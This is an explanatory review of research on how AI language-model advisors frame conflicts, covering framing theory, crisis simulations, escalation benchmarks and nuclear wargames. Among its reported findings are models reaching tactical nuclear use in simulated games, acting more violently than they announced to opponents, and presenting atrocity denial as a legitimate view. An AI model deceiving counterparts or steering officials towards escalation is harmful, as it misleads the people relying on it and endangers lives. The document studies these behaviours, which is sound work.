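# Do AI advisors' framing habits change how people think about conflict?

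## What is a frame, and what would it mean for an AI advisor to shift one?

A frame is a way of describing a situation that makes some of its features, causes and remedies stand out more than others. Political scientists study frames mostly in news reports and speeches, and psychologists study them mostly in questions about gambles and medical risks. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are a newer source of frames. People ask them to explain a dispute or a crisis, and the explanation they get frames it in a particular way. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) ran models through simulated geopolitical crises and found that they justified their choices largely in terms of stability, coordination and lower risk. That finding leaves open how such framing affects readers. Someone who consults such a model might come to describe the conflict the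 same way and choose differently as a result, or might take the useful facts and ignore the framing.

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman describes framing as selection and salience, meaning that a writer picks out some aspects of what happened and makes them more noticeable. In a complete frame, the writer defines the problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy, though many texts include only some of these. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American news, in which reporters presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

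*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes frames in communication, the words and emphasis in a text, from frames in thought, a person's own understanding of the situation. A model produces only frames in communication. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers, because they bring their own ideas. A general who has spent a career on deterrence may ignore three paragraphs on the danger of escalation (any step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict). Counting words in a model's output is therefore not, by itself, evidence of how its users think.

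In an invented border incident, two states, Arden and Belmar, claim the same valley. In spring Arden moves an artillery battery to within range of the valley. Three weeks later forty Belmar soldiers cross the line that both armies patrol, build a post two kilometres beyond it and fire on an Arden patrol, wounding one soldier. Belmar's foreign ministry then offers talks, but the post stays where it is.

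These events can be described as a spiral of mutual fear. Arden moved its guns for protection, Belmar took the move for the start of an attack and sent soldiers forward to protect itself, and each precaution now frightens the other side into the next one. The danger is the next precaution, and the natural remedy is a hotline call and a mutual pullback. This is a stability frame, which describes a conflict in terms of avoiding escalation, managing risk and coordinating with others. The same events can also be described as a test of resolve. Belmar crossed the line to find out whether Arden would respond, and it offers talks from a position it has already seized. In this description, the danger is leaving the incursion unanswered, and the natural remedy is reinforcements and a deadline.

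Both accounts can mention every event in the list, but they differ on Belmar's motives, which the events do not settle. A reader who accepts one account may therefore adopt a belief about the adversary as well as a different emphasis.

### Equivalent words and different emphasis

Equivalency framing gives the same facts in logically equivalent words. In the standard demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between Program A, which would save 200 people for certain, and Program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another 155 students saw the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people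 would die, and under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Programs C and D have the same outcomes as A and B, but only 22 percent of the second group chose C.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains, and to accept more risk for a chance to escape a loss.

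The mechanism is a curve, v(x), that gives the subjective value of an outcome x, with v(0) = 0 at the reference point. Among gains, the curve flattens as the numbers grow, so saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200. This means v(200) > ⅓ v(600), which makes the sure option more attractive. The curve also flattens among losses, so 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400. This means v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600), which makes the gamble more attractive. (The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which this sketch leaves out.) The wording matters because describing outcomes as people saved sets the reference point at 600 dead, while describing them as deaths sets it at nobody dead.

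Researchers disagree about how equivalent the two versions are for actual readers. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by David Mandel in which the effect largely disappears after accounting for how people interpret the numbers. A student who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" is considering a better option than a student who reads that 400 will die.

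Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others, with no claim that the versions are equivalent. In Druckman's opening example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether a speaker presents it as an issue of free speech or of public safety. The two accounts of the valley are emphasis frames. With equivalency framing, an advisor in that crisis might describe the same odds as either an 80 percent chance that reinforcements end the shooting or a 20 percent chance that they fail to end it.

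Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. Druckman mentions polls from the start of the Gulf War in which a majority of Americans preferred "to use military force" and the same majority preferred not "to engage in combat". This is equivalency framing if the phrases mean the same thing, but if respondents pictured air strikes for one and infantry for the other, the pollsters asked two different questions.

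The distinction also affects how worrying a framing effect is. A preference that flips between equivalent wordings rests on an arbitrary feature of the question, and Druckman counts that as a failure of competence. Changing your mind in response to emphasis framing is not necessarily such a failure. An Arden official who had never considered that Belmar might be frightened, and who changes course after reading the spiral account, may have learned something. Druckman concludes that people mostly use frames in a competent, well-reasoned way. The complaint against an advisor therefore has to be that it stresses the same considerations whatever the case, or leaves out the ones that would have mattered.

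### Facts, frame and recommendation

Besides framing events, an advisor can influence a person by selecting facts or recommending an option. If the model left the artillery battery out of its answer, Belmar's advance would look unprovoked, and the influence would come from the selection of facts. If it reported every event but told the story as a spiral, the influence would come from the frame. If it wrote "call the hotline before you send anyone", it would be making a recommendation, which is the option an advisor says to choose, as distinct from the frame in which it explains the choice. In practice these overlap. Entman's definition of a frame includes the remedy, and almost anyone who has just read the spiral account can tell which option goes with it.

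Experiments mix them as well. Payne wrote a border-dispute scenario much like the one above and posed it to language models in a loss version and a gain version. In both versions, negotiating yields half a point of territorial control for certain, matching the other side's forces yields one point with a 50 percent chance, and escalating yields two points with a 25 percent chance, so every option is worth 0.5 points on average. But the rest of the text differs. In the loss version, the occupied land "rightfully" belongs to the reader's state, which faces losing it permanently. In the gain version, the intrusion becomes a justification for expanding control. The aim of the options also changes, from securing the other side's withdrawal to gaining territory. A difference in choices between the versions could come from the gain-or-loss wording, the legal claim, or the new war aim.

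*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested the effect of talking to an AI model that makes no recommendation. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real personal dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. A quarter of the participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma. The others discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend an action or advocate a value. On a values questionnaire immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to a model gave more priority to personal over social concerns than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale built from six-point ratings. One task later, the difference had almost disappeared.

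So a conversation with a model can change what people weigh, at least briefly, even when the model recommends nothing. The cause is less clear, because the models chose which considerations to raise as well as how to describe them, and the conversations took several minutes longer than the reading. Talking a dilemma through with anyone might have had some of the same effect.

### From the model's habit to the user's choice

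For an AI advisor's framing to change how people handle conflicts, four conditions must hold, and each needs its own measure. First, the model must have a framing habit, which is a tendency to use the same frame across many questions without being asked to. Second, that frame must appear in the advice a particular user gets. Third, the user must use the frame in their own later description of the problem, which is frame adoption. Fourth, the new description must change what the user does.

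| Link | In the border case | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Framing habit | The model tells the spiral story about many different crises | Pose many questions and sort the explanations into frames |
| Advice text | An Arden official gets the spiral story | Code the reply for its frame, and for whether it accepts or challenges the user's |
| Frame adoption | The official's own memo describes two frightened governments | Code the user's later text and compare it with that of people who got another frame or no advice |
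| Choice | The official picks the hotline over reinforcements | Compare the options that randomly assigned groups choose |

A framing habit can form in pretraining or in post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. If reports of border clashes in that text usually continue with calls for restraint, the model is likely to continue such reports the same way. Payne argues that models learn human habits of judgement along with human language. Payne's evidence is that the effect of gain and loss wording disappeared when two models were given the choices in bare mathematical notation. Both models had been through post-training, however, so the result links the effect to language but doesn't show which stage produced it.

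Post-training is the later stage, in which a model learns how to answer people. Developers typically have people or other models rate candidate answers, then adjust the model to make highly rated ones more likely. If raters like a measured tone in answers about violence, that tone can spread to answers about crises that no rater saw. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found that six models differed sharply in how far their own positions steered their advice. All six could argue either side on request, so the researchers attribute the differences to training. A framing habit is likewise a default that an instruction may override.

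Default wording shows up in Rahman and colleagues' transcripts. They measured how similar one model's replies to different participants were on the same dilemma, using a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning. The replies averaged 0.88 to 0.90, while the participants' messages scored 0.49 to 0.56. Some of the uniformity must come from the scripted question that opened every conversation, but people then wrote quite different things and got much the same replies.

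Solopova and colleagues measured the framing habit by having GPT-4o assign each explanation one or two main frames, and up to four minor ones, from a list drawn from theories of international relations. Human annotators checked a subset. The result depends heavily on the list. Theirs has a single category for strategic stability and de-escalation, which they describe as deterrence and balance of power. An explanation that treats a conflict as a spiral and one that treats it as a test of resolve could both be put in this category.

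*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a rubric that a judging model uses to mark whether advice challenges the premise of the user's question or works within it. If the Arden official asks how to punish Belmar's aggression, ranking possible punishments accepts the frame, while questioning whether Belmar's actions were aggression at all challenges it.

Frame adoption is the hardest link to measure, because two texts about the same dilemma share words anyway. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's written advice with the messages that participant had received, and with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The overlap in content words was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the participant's own conversation, which is good evidence of uptake. But the comparison subtracts whatever the model writes to everybody, including its framing habits.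 If a model gave every user the spiral story and every user adopted it, the story would appear in both sets of messages and add nothing to the difference. Detecting this adoption requires a comparison group that used no model, or a model with another frame.

### What weight of advice leaves out

Research on advice-taking has a standard measure of its own, the weight of advice. A participant makes a numerical estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one:

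weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose the Arden official puts the chance of wider fighting within a month at 20 percent, the model estimates 60 percent, and the official moves to 32 percent. The weight of advice is (32 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.3. A value of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and 1 means the official adopted it completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. All three averages are below 0.5, which means people generally lean towards their own first estimate.

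The formula has gaps even for numerical estimates. It is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero, and it has no clear meaning when the final estimate falls outside the range between the two. It is even less suited to measuring whether someone has adopted a frame. One official might stay at 20 percent, for a weight of 0, and still write a memo about two frightened governments and the need for a hotline. Another might move to 60 percent, for a weight of 1, and conclude that Arden should show strength at once because wider fighting is so likely. The measure would record no influence on the first official, who took up the model's frame, and complete influence on the second, who rejected it.

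Recent theory about AI advice has the same gap. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a person's decision as a weighted average of a prior belief, an expert's estimate and a personal AI's estimate, with more weight on the sources the person considers more precise. This suits a sales forecast, but it assumes that everyone already agrees on which quantity to estimate, and in the valley, officials using the two frames disagree partly about that. An official who sees a spiral wants to know how likely the shooting is to spread, while one who sees a test of resolve wants to know how likely Belmar is to try again if Arden does nothing. An advisor who gets the official to swap one question for the other has changed the frame, and the official has no initial estimate of the new quantity to put into the formula.

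## Do language models describe conflicts in terms of stability and coordination?

In the crisis simulations that Solopova and colleagues ran, all six models gave stability and de-escalation as reasons for their choices more often than any other. Instructors had written the four simulations for graduate students at US universities. Three cover international disputes in the Middle East, around Taiwan, and in the Arctic, where the United States and Europe disagree over Greenland. The fourth covers a wildfire in the United States, with Amazon and the American Red Cross among the players.

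Each group of students played one country or organisation. In every round, the group made an economic, a security and a diplomatic choice, each from a menu of three to six options graded by severity. For the United States in the Taiwan simulation, the first security menu ranged from "passive, peacetime activities" to military operations against China. The researchers gave the same briefings and menus to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus, and asked them to explain every choice. Each model made 108 choices, 63 in the first round and 45 in the second, because the wildfire simulation had no second round. In the first round, Gemini picked the same option as the students 54 percent of the time and Grok 25 percent, with the other models in between.

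GPT-4o then sorted the explanations into eleven frames. Three of them account for about two thirds of the main labels.

| Frame | What the definition covers | Share of main frames |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic stability and de-escalation | Avoiding escalation, restraint, deterrence, signals to adversaries, balance of power | 34–38% |
| Economic and resource logic | Costs, markets, supply chains, incentives | 17–21% |
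| Multilateralism and cooperation | Alliances, coordination, coalitions, international institutions | 12–16% |

The other eight frames cover humanitarian protection, risk and uncertainty, legal order, democratic values, domestic legitimacy, technical feasibility, reputation and climate justice. Risk and uncertainty was rarely the main frame but was the most common minor one, at 15 to 24 percent.

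The models differed little in how often they described conflicts in terms of stability. Grok did so most, in about 38 percent of its explanations, compared with about 34 percent for ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen. With 108 explanations per model, that is a difference of about four explanations. Claude emphasized multilateral cooperation more than the others did, and "NATO" and "commitment" were among the words that distinguished its explanations. In their minor frames, ChatGPT and Qwen tended to add risk and uncertainty, while Claude and Mistral tended to add reputation and credibility.

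### Splitting the stability category

The leading category, stability, covers both accounts of the valley. A model might advise Arden to send reinforcements because Belmar will stay put once it expects heavy losses from another advance. That explanation would count as stability, and so would a call for both sides to pull back.

Solopova and colleagues seem to classify stability inconsistently. Their table of frames lists it under "Strategic / Deterrence", beside reputation and economic interest, but they conclude that all six models sit in a "normative-cooperative" region and rarely use adversarial reasoning. Under the table's grouping, the models should come out on the strategic side. Stability and economic logic together make up at least 51 percent of every model's main frames, and the three most common minor frames (risk, reputation and domestic legitimacy) are strategic too. The researchers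 most likely counted stability as cooperative when they placed the models.

How much this matters depends on what the stability category includes. The table below uses typical shares of 36 percent for stability and 14 percent for multilateral cooperation, and splits the stability share between restraint and deterrence in different proportions.

| Part of the stability category that is about restraint | Restraint plus multilateral cooperation | Deterrence and balance of power |
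|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50% | 0% |
| Three quarters | 41% | 9% |
| Half | 32% | 18% |
| One quarter | 23% | 27% |

If restraint makes up three quarters of the category, the published conclusion still holds, though with a smaller number. If it makes up half, economic logic, at about 19 percent, slightly exceeds restraint as the most common single frame. If it makes up less than about 31 percent, deterrence is more common than restraint and cooperation combined, and "limited adversarial reasoning" is the wrong summary.

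Deterrence seems to be part of how language models describe conflict. "Deterrence" was one of the words that distinguished ChatGPT's explanations from the other models'. In the first round of the Taiwan simulation, Claude, Gemini and the students all chose a freedom-of-navigation operation, in which the United States sends ships through contested waters to assert its right to be there. Mistral and Qwen chose military exercises with allies. An advisor can defend either move as a way to prevent war, but that argument usually relies on the threat of war.

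The cooperation category has a milder version of the problem, since it includes alliances and coalition-building. Arden could coordinate with Belmar on a mutual pullback or with its allies to force Belmar out, and GPT-4o could reasonably have labeled both plans as cooperation.

### How the set-up may have encouraged the frame

Solopova and colleagues report frames only for the models. Students who had to defend the same choices might have written about stability just as often. Without their figures, even an accurate count of restraint wouldn't show whether the models use the frame more than people do or whether the exercise prompts it.

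The menus probably encouraged explanations about stability. In the Taiwan simulation, the first diplomatic menu for the United States offered a phone call, a low-level delegation, a summit, and a partial or complete lifting of trade restrictions on Chinese goods. All five options are conciliatory, so even a committed hawk had to justify one. If the other diplomatic menus were similar, a third of all the explanations were for conciliatory steps, and roughly the same share were about stability.

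The prompt also asked one model to decide for every actor in a simulation and to plan both rounds in a single answer. Each student group, by contrast, faced rivals it did not control and saw the results of the first round before choosing again. Because the model wrote for Washington, Beijing and Taipei at once, no opponent could surprise it, which may make coordination easier to write about than it would be for an advisor to one side.

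The researchers also give no rate of agreement between GPT-4o and the people who checked its labels. Gemini and Mistral wrote only 20 to 25 words per explanation, which gives a labeller little text to judge. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, checked an AI judge more thoroughly. Two peacebuilding practitioners scored a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's scores, and Kryshtal used their assessments to calibrate the scoring rubric. The judge also scored the same 90 transcripts five times, with an agreement of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The human scores matter more, because the reruns show only that the judge was consistent, not that it was correct.

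### Payne's missing escalations

Payne provides a different kind of evidence by examining the choices models make. The experiment collected 2,550 decisions from GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning, all of which newer models have since replaced. Of these decisions, 1,000 concerned the border dispute and other international crises. In each crisis, the model could negotiate, match or escalate, with escalation carrying the highest risk.

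| Scenario | Version | Negotiate | Match | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | Loss | 24.2% | 75.0% | 0.8% |
| Maritime crisis | Gain | 54.6% | 45.4% | 0% |
| Border dispute | Loss | 25.2% | 74.8% | 0% |
| Border dispute | Gain | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Trade route | Loss | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Trade route | Gain | 82.1% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Border dispute in French | Loss | 24.8% | 68.8% | 6.4% |
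| Border dispute in French | Gain | 40.0% | 56.7% | 3.3% |

In the two military scenarios, models took more risk in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts. But in English they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. Payne contrasts this with a sports scenario, in which models coaching a losing team took the riskiest option 85.6 percent of the time. Payne suggests that words like "crisis" and "diplomacy" evoke a "responsible actor" heuristic that prioritizes stability and avoiding catastrophe.

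Payne's civilian scenarios weaken this reading. The models never chose the riskiest option in a business merger either, and in a career change they chose it at most 4.8 percent of the time. Their caution in the crises looks like their caution in other serious decisions, and sport seems to be the exception. When Payne forced GPT-4o and o3 to choose in the bare mathematical version, both picked the certain option every time, so some of this caution occurs without diplomatic vocabulary.

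The "responsible actor" is also fairly willing to send troops. In the border dispute, matching means deploying equivalent forces to confront the incursion directly, and models chose it in three quarters of the loss decisions. The scenario's wording may have contributed, because it includes the line that allied nations "expect a measured but firm response", which fits matching, the middle option.

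Payne did not sort the written rationales into frames, but two models checked them for expected-value calculations. They found these in 71 to 80 percent of the business and career rationales and 20 to 35 percent of the crisis ones, so the crisis rationales relied more on strategy than on arithmetic. One of o3's rationales recommends matching because it offers "credible deterrence, manageable escalation, and the option to negotiate later". A coder would have to decide whether that is a stability frame or a deterrence frame, a question that does not arise under Solopova and colleagues' definitions.

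### Less diplomatic tasks

The stability frame is much less dominant when the task is less like diplomacy. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a bare security dilemma. In each round, the two players either attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Both do better under lasting peace than under mutual attack, but each does best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful when attacked. Chupilkin classified the models' private reasoning by recurring phrases. In the basic version, 50.8 percent of entries contained arguments for testing cooperation because the game might go on, and 27.9 percent contained arguments for striking first as a precaution.

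That comparison gives more weight to peaceful games, because they last longer and produce more text. Of the 80 basic games, 52 ended in war, nearly all in the first round, and 28 ran for the full ten rounds. With two players each writing one entry per round, the 28 peaceful games would supply about 560 entries and the 52 wars little more than 100. Cooperative reasoning would be less common if all games were weighted equally.

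When Chupilkin let the players send each other messages, the models wrote very different ones. Open arguments for dominance or pre-emption made up 48.6 percent of GPT-5's messages and 0.2 percent of Sonnet's. Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership instead (37 percent), and Gemini about shared long-term gains (35.9 percent). GPT-5 also proposed rules to prevent surprise attacks in 29.2 percent of its messages, so the same model could sound conciliatory in one game and argue for striking first in another. The models in Solopova and colleagues' study differed by only a few points on their main frame. Models may differ less when they are given a detailed diplomatic briefing than when they are given only a list of payoffs.

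Assigned roles also matter. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) cast six models as parties to an invented maritime dispute based on the one between Turkey and Greece. GPT-4o scored their public statements for coercive rhetoric, from 0 for cooperative to 1 for ultimatums and threats. In English, the averages ranged from 0.445 to 0.87. Each model played only one part, so its habits can't be separated from its role, and a negotiator's public statement differs from private advice. Still, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest while playing the international council.

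Kryshtal tested whether models treat the two sides of a conflict as equivalent where courts or strong evidence have established who was responsible. This false balance can resemble even-handed mediation. The scoring also counted other failures, including failing to recognize ethnic slurs and presenting the denial of atrocities as a legitimate view. Across nine model configurations, the overall failure rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 percent for Grok 4. A model can fail this test without mentioning stability, and it can recommend de-escalation while clearly stating who committed a massacre.

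Most of these tasks tell a model to play a side or pick an option. In *Discursive Behavior of Generative Language Models on Geopolitical and Humanitarian Topics*, Giacalone (2026) came closer to ordinary use by asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek ten open-ended questions in Italian. Giacalone coded the answers into five tones and six frames, and concluded that neutrality is not guaranteed. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models share a preference for stability, but it is based on answers that weren't limited to a list of actions.

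Models can also accept stability as the goal but disagree about whether a defence pledge serves it. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve or to undermine stability in the strait. They asked each question in both directions, so that a model that agreed with everything would score zero. On a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US), the five US-built models averaged +0.82 on Taiwan and the five Chinese-built models averaged −0.68. Because the test measures positions on a fixed statement, it can't show which frame a model would choose unprompted.

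### The same conflict in another language

A framing habit that holds in English may not hold in other languages. In the clearest case, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The instructions required a win and contained no moral vocabulary. When the state was already far ahead, 43 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in English used words about morality, victims or disproportion, compared with 80 percent in Japanese and 93 percent in French.

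The reasons differed too. Sonnet's English answers often described a launch as the optimal move because it removed all remaining risk. Its French answers mostly described the strike as disproportionate, and its Japanese answers often mentioned the lives lost. Gemini Pro 3.1's Japanese answers described the strike as unnecessary because conventional deterrence was enough, which was the closest match to Solopova and colleagues' stability category. Touchent drew up the list of moral words after reading the answers, so the exact percentages are exploratory.

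Poor translation can't be the whole explanation. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Five of the nine models showed no effect of language, and most of those launched in almost every run.

French made models more aggressive in some tests and less aggressive in others, so a language shouldn't be assumed to have one fixed effect. In Payne's border dispute, switching to French raised escalation from zero to 6.4 percent in the loss version, and Payne suggests that French-language text presents escalation as a more acceptable policy. In Touchent's game, when the state was already winning, French cut Sonnet's launches from 40 percent to zero and raised Gemini Pro's from 53 percent to 100. Turkish also had mixed effects on Mehmetcik's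 negotiators. It raised Llama-4's coercion score from 0.645 to 0.765 and lowered Gemini's from 0.480 to 0.185, although Gemini made no concessions in Turkish.

Language affects political positions more consistently. All 11 models that Guey and colleagues tested leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. Portuguese, which they added as a check, moved the average only 0.12 points in the same direction, so most of the shift is specific to Mandarin.

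Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, extended this to 112 languages and the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated ten pairs of opposing statements. One pair attributes Russia's invasion either to concern for its own security or to an ambition to dominate Ukraine, the same disagreement about motive as in the two accounts of the valley. Chupilkin subtracted agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from agreement with the pro-Russian ones to get a balance between −100 and 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but the balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. These figures pool all ten pairs, and the models were rating statements someone else had written. Still, the results suggest that two officials who ask the same model about the war, each in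 their own language, may get noticeably different accounts of it.

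## Do the models' recommendations match their language?

Calm wording can accompany forceful advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro what the United States should do after conventional Chinese strikes had destroyed half its nuclear arsenal. Gemini rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and also rejected doing nothing. It recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons, which would set a red line while "preserving options for de-escalation". A coder who read only the explanation could classify this answer under stability, even though it recommends a nuclear threat.

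The answer may be coherent, since Solopova and colleagues include deterrence in their stability category. Few researchers have coded both the explanations and the choices in the same answers, so most of the evidence comes from counting choices and reading samples of the reasoning behind them.

### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base. In each game, one model controlled eight invented nations through a 14-day crisis. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated, in no predictable pattern, and none reduced tensions over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only one of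 the five without post-training on human ratings, escalated most.

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, published a benchmark of 400 foreign-policy scenarios and tested seven models on it. Elbaum and Panter report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

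Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested newer models on nuclear policy. They told each model it was an advisor and asked it to recommend one of five options. The 76 escalation scenarios varied which nuclear-armed state had to decide, and each model answered every prompt five times.

| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or force | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
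| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 42% | 20% | 0.8% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 36% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 29% | 11% | 1.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 45% | 22% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 48% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 50% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 39% | 15% | 0.9% |

Six of the eight models recommended some kind of escalation more often than not, though they almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon. The models chose from one option for restraint and four for escalation, two of them nuclear. A model picking at random would choose restraint 20 percent of the time and a nuclear option 40 percent of the time, so all eight leaned towards restraint by that standard. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so they can't say whether an experienced official would have been more or less forceful.

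Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. This is a reason not to rank the models on a single scale from calm to aggressive.

The models' answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did this on 42 percent. An official who asks once sees only one of the possible answers, with an explanation that doesn't indicate that another run might recommend something different.

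### Restrained words in simulated nuclear wars

Models were far more willing to use nuclear weapons when they played the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

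Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. The most accommodating choice was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of all actions. (A random accident rule occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, so these rates may overstate deliberate use somewhat.)

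Much of the models' reasoning for the strikes sounds restrained. In one game, Claude described a limited nuclear strike as a way to show that it would not accept conventional defeat "while keeping the door open for de-escalation". In another, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes and called them "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then turned that order into an all-out nuclear war.

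Payne also measured mismatches between what the models announced and what they did. When Claude's actions were low on the ladder, they matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the ladder, which includes nuclear signalling, they were more violent than announced 70 percent of the time. This is evidence that Claude deceived its opponents, which the game allowed. It doesn't show that a model would understate its recommendation to the official it was advising, and I see no reason in these data to assume it would.

 

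In some cases, the models' wording matched their choices. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote about avoiding a spiral and mostly acted accordingly. When it played a copy of itself over an alliance dispute, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Touchent tests the link on a small sample from the board game in which models advise a nuclear-armed state. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6's English answers for a state that was already winning, 1 of the 13 that used moral vocabulary recommended a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 without it. The model wrote its reasoning and its decision together, so the words may have influenced the choice or merely accompanied it. Moral objections to a strike are also more specific than talk of stability, so the same link may not hold for a stability frame.

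### One model, very different results

GPT-5.2 appears in several of these studies, which makes it possible to hold the model roughly constant and see how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solopova and colleagues | Choose for every actor in a crisis and explain each choice | Stability is the main frame in about 34% of explanations |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a nuclear-armed state, one choice from five | Recommends nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers |
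| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reaches tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state that can run out of time | Reaches tactical nuclear use in every game |
| Touchent | Advise a state on the last move, with orders to win and no possible retaliation | Recommends a launch in 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If the probability of use is p on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one use in n turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2 percent per turn, about Gemini's rate in the benchmark, the chance over 20 turns is 33 percent. At GPT-5.2's rate of under 0.01 percent, it is less than 0.2 percent. Extra turns alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every deadline game. It must have either faced different situations on those turns than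 in the benchmark or responded differently to similar ones.

Whether a model plays a leader or advises one doesn't explain the gap either, since GPT-5.2 was an advisor in Touchent's game and recommended a launch almost every time. The objective seems to matter more. Touchent's prompt required a win. Payne's deadlines made falling behind the same as losing, but they were tied to particular scenarios, whose other details may also have contributed.

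League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the objective more directly. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, let them set their own goals and accepted any move the players could describe. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of these results. Their game also differed from Payne's in both its free-form moves and its self-chosen goals, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of those changes.

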